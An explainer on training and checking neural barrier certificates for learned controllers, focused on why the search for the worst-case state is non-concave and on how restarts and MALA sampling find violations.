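# Searching for the worst-case state when certifying a learned controller

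## What it takes to certify a learned controller

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a machine's current state and picks its next action. Because the controller is trained, its designers have no derivation that shows how it will behave. Certifying it means giving an argument that the machine will never reach a state the designers want to rule out. One such argument uses a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region of safe states that the machine never leaves once it is inside. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, lists barrier functions among the three common types of control certificate, along with Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics. When the barrier certificate is itself a neural network, designers can train it by searching the region for the state where the guarantee fails worst, which is most of the difficulty,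 and then changing the network to repair the failure there.

The form of the method described below comes from two papers. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) wanted a robot to learn by trial and reward without any accidents during training. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) wanted safety guarantees that hold even though real motors have limited strength.

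### States that are safe now and already doomed

A state, s, is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment. The controller is a policy, π, that assigns an action to each state. The machine and its policy form a closed loop, in which each state determines the next. The user names a set of unsafe states, and the policy must keep the closed loop out of them forever.

A controller can avoid the unsafe set at the next step and still be unable to avoid it later. Suppose a car is heading for a wall, its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 metres per second each second. At 12 metres per second, the car needs 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from the wall, it hasn't crashed, so the state is safe by the user's definition, but no action can prevent the crash. Luo and Ma call such a state irrecoverable, and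 they call a state viable if some policy can start there and stay safe forever.

The user can usually write down the unsafe states. The irrecoverable ones depend on how the machine moves, and nobody has a list of them at the start. A learner can find them by crashing, and several earlier reinforcement learning methods do this by comparing safe runs with unsafe ones. By Luo and Ma's count, those methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a pendulum whose state is just two numbers. Avoiding unsafe runs entirely requires predicting which states are dangerous before the machine reaches them.

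### Three conditions and an induction

Barrier certificates come from the verification of systems with known equations. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, used them to prove safety without computing the set of all states that the system can reach, which had been the costly step in nearly every earlier method. Luo and Ma use a version for discrete time, where the system moves in steps. Their certificate is a function h that gives one number for each state, and the certified region C is the set of states with h(s) ≥ 0. The function has to meet three conditions:

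- **Start condition:** h(s₀) ≥ 0 for every state s₀ in which the system may start.
- **Exclusion condition:** h(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s.
- **Step condition:** if h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s′ that may follow s under the policy.

Safety for all time follows by induction. The system starts in C, by the start condition. If it is in C after t steps, the step condition ensures that it is in C after t + 1 steps, so it is in C after any number of steps. C contains no unsafe states, by the exclusion condition, so the system never visits one. Control theorists call C forward invariant because the system never leaves it after starting there. A region that satisfies all three conditions also cannot contain an irrecoverable state, since every policy eventually reaches the unsafe set from such a state, so nobody has to identify the irrecoverable states.

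Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, strengthen the step condition by limiting how fast h may fall. They require h(s′) ≥ h(s) − γ(h(s)), where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0 and γ(r) ≤ r. Luo and Ma's condition, h(s′) ≥ 0, is the most permissive case, with γ(r) = r.

### Predicting a set of next states

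The step condition refers to every state that may follow s, but Luo and Ma do not assume that the laws of motion are known, so they learn a dynamics model from data. Given a state s and an action a, the model returns a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a). They call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. With a calibrated model, the induction still holds, because every state in the predicted set has h ≥ 0 and the true next state is in that set.

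When the model is uncertain, it predicts a wider range of next states. All of them must land inside C, so the certifiable region tends to shrink. Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), starts with a safe policy that earns little reward. It then repeatedly gathers data inside the current region, refits the model, trains a new certificate and improves the policy while ensuring that the certificate still holds. As better data narrow the model's predictions, the region can grow.

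In practice the predicted set is crude. Luo and Ma train five networks on the same data, and T̂(s, a) consists of the mean prediction of each. These five points will almost never include the true next state, so the induction relies on the assumption that the boundary of C does not pass between the predictions and the true state. Luo and Ma say they are not aiming for a formal end-to-end guarantee, and they call obtaining a theoretically calibrated model an open problem.

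### Building two of the conditions into the formula

Training a network to satisfy three conditions at once is awkward, since a change that helps with one may spoil another. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, accept this and put a penalty on violations of each condition at sampled states. Luo and Ma choose a formula for h that takes care of the start and exclusion conditions whatever the network's weights are:

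h(s) = 1 − Softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s)

Here f is a neural network whose weights are the certificate parameters φ. Softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is smooth and always positive. The designer writes the function B by hand so that it is about 0 at ordinary safe states and greater than 1 at unsafe ones.

At the starting state the two network terms cancel, and Softplus(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, so h(s₀) ≈ 0.31 and the start condition holds. At an unsafe state, B alone exceeds 1 and the Softplus term lowers h further, so h is negative and the exclusion condition holds too. Where B is 0, h(s) ≥ 0 exactly when f(s) exceeds f(s₀) by no more than log(e − 1) ≈ 0.54. Within the safe set, training can only move this one contour line of f.

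The version that Luo and Ma ran has a small flaw. Their appendix sets B to 100(|θ|/θ_max − 1), or 0 where that is negative, for a pole whose angle θ must stay within θ_max. They describe this B as equal to 1 at the limit, but the formula gives 0 there and reaches 1 only at 1.01 times the limit. Between those two angles, h can be positive at a state that counts as unsafe. On their simplest pendulum task, this band runs from 1.5 to 1.515 radians, and the pole is horizontal at about 1.571, so the error does little physical harm. Making B start to rise at 0.99 times the limit would fix it.

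### One maximum in place of infinitely many checks

What remains is the step condition, which has to hold at every one of the infinitely many states in C. Luo and Ma measure how badly it fails at a single state with a violation function:

U(s) = the maximum of −h(s′) over all s′ in T̂(s, π(s))

If the worst predicted next state has h = −0.2, it lies outside the region and U(s) = 0.2. If all the predicted states lie inside, U(s) is zero or negative. The step condition therefore holds exactly when U(s) ≤ 0 for every s in C, that is, when the maximum of U over C is at most 0. A single state in C with positive U is a counterexample that refutes the certificate.

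Training then becomes a min-max problem:

minimise over φ the maximum of U(s) over all s in C

The inner search looks for the worst-case state with the certificate held fixed, and the outer training changes φ to lower the value of U found there. Both use the gradient, which is the list of a function's slopes in each coordinate and points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. The inner search steps uphill along it, and the outer training steps downhill. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line joining any two of its points. Such a function has no lesser peaks, so uphill steps of suitable size reliably lead to the top. U is made of neural networks and need not be concave, so CRABS keeps a population of candidate states and moves them uphill with some noise.

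Checking the condition on a grid instead of searching for the worst-case state is practical only for small systems. Zhao and colleagues lay a mesh of 28 × 28 points over the two-number state of a steered car. At 100 points per coordinate, a two-number state needs 10⁴ points and a ten-number state needs 10²⁰. A grid also leaves gaps, and zero training loss on the sampled states does not prove that the conditions hold between them. Zhao and colleagues pass the trained networks to a solver that checks the conditions everywhere, and when the solver rejects a candidate, they retrain with stricter margins. For the car, the solver accepted a certificate after they raised the margin on the condition for motion at the boundary from 0 to 0.01.

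In the min-max problem, unlike an ordinary worst-case problem, the set over which one maximises depends on φ. Shakhesi and colleagues point out that before training, nobody knows which sampled states will end up in the region and so have to satisfy the condition. They write that existing methods often fix a set in advance and enforce the condition on all of it, which is more than the proof needs. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with the region's boundary in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. Each update of the weights moves the boundary, so they enclose it again in every training iteration.

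A tiny region can satisfy the three conditions, but a controller confined to it is of little use. Luo and Ma therefore add a penalty wherever the new h falls below the h of the previous round. Liu and colleagues add a term that pushes the boundary outwards at sampled states.

### Continuous time and limited motors

Liu and colleagues work in continuous time. A discrete step can jump out of C from deep inside, but a continuous path must pass through the boundary, the states with h(s) = 0, so it is enough to check those states. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace this to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that C is forward invariant exactly when ḣ, the rate at which h changes along the motion, is at least 0 at every boundary state.

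The theorem requires the gradient of h to be non-zero on the boundary. Suppose a single coordinate x falls at a steady rate of 1, and h = x³. At x = 0 the gradient is 0, so ḣ is also 0 and the condition on ḣ holds, but the system still leaves the region x ≥ 0.

The other change is that Liu and colleagues do not certify a fixed policy. They train a control barrier function, which the machine uses while it runs: a filter takes the input that some ordinary controller proposes and, at the boundary, alters it as little as possible so that h does not fall. For this to work, at least one input within the motors' limits must keep h from falling at each boundary state. The violation function measures the shortfall:

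U(s) = −(the largest ḣ that any allowed input achieves at s)

Liu and colleagues call this quantity the saturation risk, because a motor at its limit is said to saturate. (They write φ for the barrier function and use the opposite sign, so φ is negative inside the region.) Their training problem is again a min-max, and the inner search covers only the boundary of C.

The car shows what goes wrong when a designer ignores the limits. A designer might first try h = d − v, which requires one second's worth of distance. Under full braking ḣ = 6 − v, so at the boundary state with 18 metres left and a speed of 18 metres per second, U = 12. The car would need 27 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time. At 10 metres and 10 metres per second, U = 4, but the car needs only about 8.3 metres and can still stop. A positive U therefore shows that the certificate has failed at that state, but not whether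 the machine can still be kept safe. The function h = d − v²/12, which subtracts the actual stopping distance, fixes the car's certificate because full braking gives ḣ = 0 all along the boundary.

One can work out a car's stopping distance by hand, but Liu and colleagues used a neural network to find the correction for their test system, a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, which has ten state variables and four inputs. They start from a function like d − v, which combines a safety margin with its rate of change, and subtract (n(s) − n(s_e))², where n is the network and s_e is a state that any sensible region should contain, such as the upright equilibrium. A square is never negative, so the learned term can remove states from the region but can never add dangerous ones. The square is zero at s_e, so that state stays in. Like Luo and Ma's Softplus formula, this design leaves only the condition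 on the motion to train.

If training leaves some boundary states with positive U, the filter will eventually face a problem with no solution. Engineers usually add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the barrier condition in exchange for a penalty. Liu and colleagues do this too, and note that the safety guarantee is lost whenever the slack is used. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves that, in its controller, slack can relax the learned barrier condition but never the input limits. Software cannot make a motor stronger, so when the two conflict, the barrier condition has to be relaxed.

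Liu and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are fully known and that ḣ varies linearly with the input. The best allowed input is then always at a corner of the set of allowed inputs. Four rotors, each running between zero and full power, give 16 corners, so computing U at any one state takes 16 evaluations, with no approximation over the inputs. But they too have to search by climbing to find the boundary state where U is largest.

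## Why the search for the worst state is non-concave

A search that climbs the gradient of U stops at a local maximum, a state where U is at least as large as at all nearby allowed states. The worst-case state is the global maximum, where U is largest over the whole certified region C. The search can stop at a local maximum where U is negative even though U is positive elsewhere in C.

### What concavity would guarantee

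As a formula, concavity of U means that for any two states a and b and any fraction t between 0 and 1,

U(ta + (1 − t)b) ≥ tU(a) + (1 − t)U(b)

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. If U is concave and C is convex, every local maximum is also global. Suppose the search has stopped at a, and another state b in C has a higher U. The segment from a to b lies in C, and along it U never drops below the straight line rising from U(a) to U(b). So some states arbitrarily close to a have a higher U than a, which means a is not a local maximum.

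If U were concave, the gradient at a state a would also bound how much a search could still gain. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so U(b) ≤ U(a) + gD for every b in C, where g is the length of the gradient at a and D is the greatest distance between two states in C. If U(a) = −0.2, g = 0.01 and D = 10, then U is at most −0.1 everywhere in C, which proves the step condition after one climb. Without concavity, a small gradient at a does not bound U at distant states.

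A function that is not concave can still have a single peak. The bell curve e^(−s²) is not concave because it flattens out on both sides, but moving uphill from any point leads towards s = 0. Luo and Ma accordingly write only that there "could be" multiple local maxima.

### A cubic with three local maxima

Suppose the state is a single number s and h(s) = 1 − s², so that C is the interval from −1 to 1. The closed loop takes the machine from s to

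f(s) = 2.9s(1 − s²) + 0.1

(Here f is the motion of the closed loop, not the network inside Luo and Ma's formula for h.) There is one predicted next state, so U(s) = −h(f(s)) = f(s)² − 1. The slope of U is 2f(s)f′(s). It is zero where f′ is zero, at s = ±0.577, and where f is zero, at s = −0.982 and s = −0.035. The zeros of f are the bottoms of valleys, where U = −1. C then contains three local maxima:

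| Local maximum | Next state | U | Starting states that lead there | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.577 | 1.216 | 0.479 | −0.035 to 1 | 52% |
| s = −0.577 | −1.016 | 0.033 | −0.982 to −0.035 | 47% |
| s = −1 (edge) | 0.1 | −0.99 | −1 to −0.982 | 1% |

Halfway between the two inner peaks, at s = 0, U is −0.99. Concavity would require at least 0.256 there.

A climb that ends at s = −0.577 still refutes the certificate, though it understates the worst violation by a factor of about fifteen. A climb from s = −0.99 finds no violation. Uphill is to the left there, so small steps take the search to the edge at −1, where it stops with U = −0.99. Larger steps also go left, and the correction returns the state to −1. Few starting states lead to the edge, but a designer who expects trouble near the boundary may well start from one of them.

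The certificate is simple, since the function h is concave with a single peak and C is one interval. The extra peaks of U come from the motion f and from the minus sign in front of h.

### Where the extra peaks come from

Even when the motion is linear, the minus sign can make U non-concave. If h is concave, −h is convex, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. With the same h and f(s) = 1.2s + 0.1, U has a local maximum at each edge, 0.69 at s = 1 and 0.21 at s = −1. Making h convex would make U concave, but the states with h < 0 would then form a convex set, and C would be everything outside it, which is unbounded. So when the motion is linear and no two states share a next state, U cannot be concave everywhere if the certified region is bounded.

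A neural certificate adds more local maxima. Many networks consist of ReLU units, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Three such units can form a tent: ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2) rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, then falls to 0 at s = 2 and stays there. Three more units can form another tent elsewhere, and ordinary training doesn't limit the number of tents. A designer can restrict a network's weights so that its output is convex in its input. If Luo and Ma's formula uses such a network and B is convex, then h is concave and C is convex. But −h is then convex, which brings back the local maxima at the edges.

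To compute U, one passes the state through the policy, then the dynamics model, then the certificate. If all three are ReLU networks, together they form one deep ReLU network, which is linear on each of many pieces of the state space. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) on the number of pieces, for d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and each of the three networks has two hidden layers of 100 units. The bound is 10⁸ for the certificate alone and 10²⁴ for all three together. A trained network may have far fewer pieces, and most pieces need not contain a peak, but stacking the networks allows for many more peaks.

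In Luo and Ma's method, U is also the worst (largest) value over five predicted next states, and the maximum of several concave functions need not be concave. Suppose one prediction gives 0.3 − (s − 0.5)² and another gives 0.2 − (s + 0.5)². Each has one peak, but their maximum has two, at s = 0.5 and s = −0.5, with a valley just below zero between them. A designer can avoid these extra peaks by searching each prediction separately and keeping the largest result, which requires five searches.

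Liu, Liu and Dolan's U is instead computed for the best allowed input, so it is the smallest of 16 values. Taking the minimum preserves concavity, but it creates ridges where the best input switches from one corner to another and the gradient jumps.

A climb can get stuck because of the shape of C, even when U is a straight line. Let C consist of the two intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and let U(s) = s. A climb that starts in the left interval stops at −1, although U reaches 2 in the right one. In Luo and Ma's formula, C is roughly the set of safe states where a network's output stays below a threshold, and this set may be disconnected. In discrete time the search has to cover every piece, because the machine may jump from one to another. In continuous time it can safely ignore any piece that does not contain the starting state, because a path cannot cross the gap without leaving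 C.

Searching only the boundary, as Liu, Liu and Dolan do, has a similar drawback. The rim of a convex disc is not convex. On the unit disc, the concave function −x² + 0.1y has one local maximum, at the top, where its value is 0.1. Restricted to the rim, it has a second local maximum at the bottom, where its value is −0.1.

### How hard the exact question is

When there are several peaks, a simple climb can stop at one that isn't the highest, and no known algorithm finds the highest peak quickly for every ReLU network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input produces an output in a given range. Checking a proposed input is easy, but finding one is as hard as any problem in NP, and no known method solves the hardest of those problems quickly in every case.

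Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause contains three true-or-false variables or their negations, and it is satisfied when at least one of the three is true. The puzzle is to find out whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

The published proof has a gap that one can check by hand. The network's inputs range from 0 to 1, so the proof needs a way to exclude the values in between. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and requires a result between 0 and ε. At x = ½ both terms are 0, so ½ passes, and setting every input to ½ satisfies any formula. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repair the construction and show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. The later version, *Reachability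 In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a missing bound on the size of the numbers in a solution. Neither version gives reason to doubt the claim itself.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that links the hardness directly to local maxima. It uses four ReLU units per clause. Three add to the output when their literal (a variable or its negation) is above ½, and the fourth subtracts the surplus when more than one literal is true. If every input is 0 or 1, a satisfied clause contributes exactly ⅓ and an unsatisfied one 0. If every input is ½, each clause contributes −⅙.

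Soltanalian proves that rounding all inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. Every point near a corner of the input box rounds to that corner, so each corner is a local maximum. A formula with 20 variables therefore gives more than a million local maxima, and the highest reaches a third of the number of clauses only if the formula can be satisfied.

Such a network g can be built into a certificate problem. Let the state consist of the inputs x and an extra number t, and let C contain the states with x in the box and t ≥ 0. At each step the closed loop leaves x unchanged and replaces t by τ − g(x), where τ is a threshold. The step condition then holds exactly when g never exceeds τ on the box. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A method that always found a value equal to at least 1% of any positive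 maximum would be enough to determine whether the maximum is positive, which is what the designer needs to know.

All these results are about algorithms that must work on every network, so they do not show that a particular controller is hard to check. Katz and colleagues ran their solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Checking every combination of active and inactive units in one network would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In the main tests, the solver never had to guess the states of more than 69 units at once. For one property, it settled 41 of the 45 networks with about 1.5 million guesses in total and ran out of time on the other four.

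The difficulty of finding the exact maximum depends heavily on the number of state variables. An algorithm can find it by checking every linear piece, because on each bounded piece U is largest at a corner. For a fixed depth and number of state variables, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the network's width. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the bound on the number of pieces is 10⁴ for two state variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no method does essentially better in the worst case. They also show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow. Luo and Ma's tasks have only two to four state variables, which helps, but computing their U involves several networks in a row.

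The hard cases do not depend on exact relationships among the weights, which training would be unlikely to produce. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. For m clauses, the margin between the two cases grows in proportion to m and exceeds the combined effect of the noise, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). Noise of this size therefore does not make exact checking fast for every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check.

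### What restarts found on image classifiers

Some of the best evidence on the peaks of trained networks comes from image classifiers, where the inner search is for a small change to an image that raises the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues expected this non-concave problem to be intractable but found it surprisingly manageable (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017). They took five images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. They ran projected gradient ascent (uphill steps, each followed by a return to the allowed set) from 100,000 random points in a small box around each image, continuing each run until the loss levelled off.

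The runs ended at maxima about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss fell by a constant factor in the middle, so the maxima were separate peaks. If a certificate's U behaved like this, any single climb would give a fair estimate of the worst violation. Mądry and colleagues add that their experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values.

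Searches that reach similar losses can still give different verdicts, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image is misclassified. In the conference version of Mądry and colleagues (2018), the MNIST network classified 93.2% of test images correctly against a single 40-step climb per image, but 90.4% against 20 restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found a larger drop on CIFAR10, from 57.2% against 100 steps without restarts to 52.9% with 1,000 restarts, though the second figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, where chance alone could shift it by a point or two. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that even three random starts per image raise the success of attacks on more recent vision models. Similarly, when the peaks of U lie close to zero, a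 small difference in the value reached decides whether the search finds a counterexample.

There are two reasons to doubt that the clustering carries over to a region of states. First, all the points in Mądry and colleagues' box are variants of one image, whereas C may contain both a pole standing upright and a pole about to fall. In the cubic example, a search within 0.1 of s = 0.5 finds one peak, and a search over all of C finds three, with values from −0.99 to 0.479. Second, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, whereas a state has only two to ten numbers. One conjecture is that the clustering arises because each pixel contributes only a little to the loss and these effects average out. If so, a state would offer much less of that averaging.

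Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that when the allowed set is larger, the worst-case input can jump further after a tiny change in the network's weights. This gives some support to the worry about size. However, they study the loss landscape over weights, so the result does not measure how much the peaks over inputs differ in height.

Training may make the peaks less alike. It lowers U at the states the search finds but not directly at the others, so the high peaks that remain tend to be hard to find. Mądry and colleagues saw no such outliers in their adversarially trained networks, but they searched with the same kind of climb they had used in training. The direct test for a certificate would be to run many climbs over all of C and compare their final values.

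### When the gradient itself misleads

Gradient ascent can also fail before it reaches a local maximum. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) lists six ways in which gradient attacks on classifiers fail and make a weak model look robust. Sometimes part of the model has a gradient that is zero or cannot be computed. In other cases the gradient is so noisy that following it does not improve the objective. Attacks also get stuck in flat regions where no adversarial example exists, or stop too early, as in two published evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps.

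Controllers have flat regions because motors have limits. Luo and Ma's policy keeps its action between −1 and 1 by passing a network's output through the function tanh, which levels off at both ends. When that output is 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.00018, so the action contributes almost nothing to the gradient of U. The gradient is correct for tiny moves, but a longer move could bring the policy off its limit and change the action completely. The bell curve is even flatter at s = 5, where its slope is about 10⁻¹⁰, so a climb with ordinary step sizes would hardly leave its starting point.

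Two of the failures are unrelated to the landscape. Pintor and colleagues found that the four most widely used Python libraries for attacking classifiers returned the last point of a climb even when the classifier had already misclassified an earlier one. A certificate search should keep the worst state it has visited. The paper also describes attacks that optimise against a simplified stand-in and then fail on the real model. A search through a learned dynamics model runs the same risk, because it finds the states where the model predicts failure, and the machine may fail in others.

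To detect bad flat regions, Pintor and colleagues remove the limit on the size of the change and run the attack again. Adversarial examples exist without the limit, so an attack that still fails must be stuck. The analogous test for a certificate is to let the search leave C, since some states outside usually have successors that are also outside. The cubic example passes this test because an unrestricted climb from s = −0.99 continues to the left, and U is positive from about s = −1.13 onwards. The gradient is usable, but it points out of C, away from both counterexamples inside.

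## How several local maxima are found

A designer can look for several local maxima by running gradient ascent from many random starting states and keeping all the end points. If each start leads to the worst-case state with probability p, then k independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k.

In the cubic example, about 52% of the starting states in C lead to the highest peak, so a single climb misses it 48% of the time and five climbs all miss it only 2.6% of the time. If the fraction p of starting states that lead to the worst-case state is 0.001, a thousand climbs all miss it 37% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 3/p climbs, or 3,000.

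p can easily be this small when the state has many variables. Suppose the starts that lead to the highest peak span half the width of C in each coordinate. With two state variables p is ¼, but with ten, as in Liu, Liu and Dolan's quadcopter, it is 1/1,024. If they span only a tenth of the width, p is 1/100 with two variables and 10⁻¹⁰ with ten, and the designer would need about 30 billion climbs. A high peak can also be narrow, so the worst violation may be among the hardest to find. The designer can use the formula to see how quickly the number of climbs needed grows as p shrinks, but can rarely use it to decide when to stop, because p is rarely known.

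Refuting a certificate takes fewer climbs than finding its worst-case state, because any peak with positive U is a counterexample. In the cubic example, 99% of starts end at one. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) makes the same point about a local optimiser used to find input signals that make a system violate its specification.

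### A noisy climb with an acceptance test

Luo and Ma keep 10,000 candidate states and move each of them with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a method for drawing random samples from a probability density. They choose a density over C proportional to

w(s) = exp(τU(s))

so that states with a large U come up more often. The weight τ controls how much more often. They set it to 30, which makes a state e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as one whose U is lower by 0.1. (A further term in the density keeps the candidates in C.)

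A candidate at state s moves as follows, where η is the step size:

1. Take an uphill step of ητ∇U(s), where ∇U(s) is the gradient of U at s.
2. Add noise √(2η)ζ, where ζ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The result is the proposal ŝ.
3. Compute α, the smaller of 1 and w(ŝ)q(s | ŝ) / (w(s)q(ŝ | s)), where q(b | a) is the density with which steps 1 and 2 lead from a to b. Move to ŝ with probability α, and otherwise stay at s.

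The two q terms correct for the uphill step, because that step makes some moves more likely to be proposed than their reverse. Suppose a candidate in the cubic example is at the highest peak, s = 0.577, and η is 0.001. The gradient is zero there, so the proposal only adds noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. If the noise moves the candidate to 0.622, U falls from 0.479 to 0.454 and w drops to 47% of its value at the peak. From 0.622, the uphill step points back towards the peak, which makes the return move 1.6 times as likely to be proposed as the outward one. Multiplying these two ratios gives an acceptance probability of about 0.76.

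The algorithm printed in the paper has the acceptance test backwards. It draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts the proposal when u ≥ α, but according to the text of the same appendix, the proposal should be accepted with probability α, which means when u ≤ α. The printed test would reject every proposal with α = 1 and accept nearly all of the worst ones, so the candidates would drift away from the maxima. This is presumably a misprint, since such a search would hardly have trained a usable certificate. The symbol τ also has two meanings: the weight in the main text and the step size in the appendix.

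Luo and Ma choose the step size so that the candidates accept about 60% of their proposals. With much smaller steps, they would accept nearly every proposal but hardly move. With much larger steps, most proposals would land where U is low, so the candidates would mostly stay where they are.

The search takes a lot of computation even for small systems. Each evaluation of U runs the policy, the certificate and five dynamics networks with four hidden layers each. On Swing, a task in which a cart swings a pole and the state has four variables, a typical run takes about 60 hours on one graphics card. Learning barrier functions takes 33 of those hours, including both the search and the updates of φ. A full run on each of the other three tasks takes about 12 hours.

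### What the noise adds to restarts

Luo and Ma prefer MALA to plain gradient ascent because repeated runs of ascent are likely to end at the same state, which would waste most of a large population. They report no experiment comparing the two. The first part of their argument, that runs are likely to end at the same state, clearly holds in the cubic example, where 10,000 runs of plain ascent would end at only three different states.

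With MALA, the candidates near the highest peak would instead spread around it with a standard deviation of about 0.04. That gives training some variety, but all of these states belong to one peak. The noise may also move candidates from one peak to another, depending on how deep the valley between them is.

The valley next to the local maximum at the edge of C is only 0.01 deep, and w at the bottom is still 74% of its value at the edge. The noise therefore easily moves candidates across the valley, and they then climb to the peak at s = −0.577. As a result, the search finds a violation even from the 1% of starts where plain ascent finds none.

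Candidates cannot realistically cross the valley between the two inner peaks in small steps, however, because its bottom lies 1.03 below the lower peak and w there is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its value at that peak. Nor can they realistically jump it in one move, because the peaks are 1.15 apart and an acceptance rate near 60% keeps the noise below about 0.1 per step. A candidate that starts on the left side of C will therefore stay there for any practical length of time.

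If the candidates were true samples from this density, nearly all of them would be at the higher peak, where w is about 650,000 times as large as at the lower one. In practice, about half would stay at each inner peak because the random starts put them there. This helps a designer who wants several maxima, but the chance that the population contains the worst one still depends on the restart formula. The noise mainly frees candidates from shallow traps and spreads them around each peak.

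A smaller weight makes the valleys easier to cross. With τ = 3, w at the bottom of the central valley is about 4.5% of its value at the lower peak, so candidates occasionally cross. But the candidates around the highest peak also spread about three times as far, and fewer are close to a maximum.

*Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) makes more limited use of random perturbations, adding them to projected gradient ascent on a trained network. On a smooth function, a small perturbation where the gradient nearly vanishes will generally move the ascent away from a saddle point, which is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another. It doesn't help at a local maximum, because the ascent returns to the same point.

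Work on testing autonomous systems provides some evidence that sampling helps find a variety of failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of MALA in which each candidate has momentum and follows the gradient for several steps before the acceptance test. In its experiments, which include a simulated lunar lander, the method found diverse and likely failures more efficiently than the alternatives. It requires gradients through the whole system and is best suited to systems where those gradients are quick to compute. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also treats the search for failures as sampling, to avoid getting stuck at local optima.

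### Reusing candidates after the certificate changes

Each update of φ changes U, so the search has to be repeated. But one gradient step changes h only slightly, and the old maxima are usually close to the new ones. Luo and Ma therefore start each search from the previous search's final candidates. In each iteration they move the candidates with MALA and then update φ using all those in C.

The penalty for shrinking the region is an average over the state space, and Luo and Ma estimate it from the same population of candidates. This takes little extra computation, but the candidates gather where U is large, so the estimate gives little weight to the rest of the region.

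Liu and colleagues use an inner search, which they call the critic, that takes 20 uphill steps from each of 500 boundary states with a learning rate of 0.001. Half of these states are new random points on the boundary, and the other half come from the previous search. In 20 steps, a candidate can move at most 0.02 times the length of the largest gradient along its path, which may not be far. Reusing candidates lets them continue climbing, so a candidate used in ten searches has taken 200 steps.

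Reusing half of each batch also halves the sampling needed to find new starting points, which is considerable work when they must lie on the boundary. Liu and colleagues draw one point at random inside the region and a second one close to it. If the line between them crosses the boundary, they keep the crossing point. With the settings in their appendix, the two points are typically only about 0.0015 apart, so most pairs lie entirely inside the region and give no crossing point. Points inside the region can also be hard to find. In one of their tests the region filled about 0.02% of the state domain, so a state drawn at random from the domain would land in it about once in 5,000 tries. When they raised the batch size from 100 to 500, training time rose from 1.88 hours to 11, and they attribute the slowdown mainly to sampling the boundary.

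The drawback of reusing candidates is that an update of φ can create a new peak far from all of them. Suppose every candidate is at a peak near s = −0.5, and the update that lowers this peak raises another near s = 0.5. The candidates are still on the old peak, where the gradient gives no information about the new one.

Fresh starts guard against this, though slowly if the new peak is hard to reach. If each fresh start has probability p = 0.001 of reaching the new peak, all 250 in one of Liu and colleagues' batches will miss it 78% of the time. The chance of missing it in ten successive searches is about 8%, if the peak stays in place.

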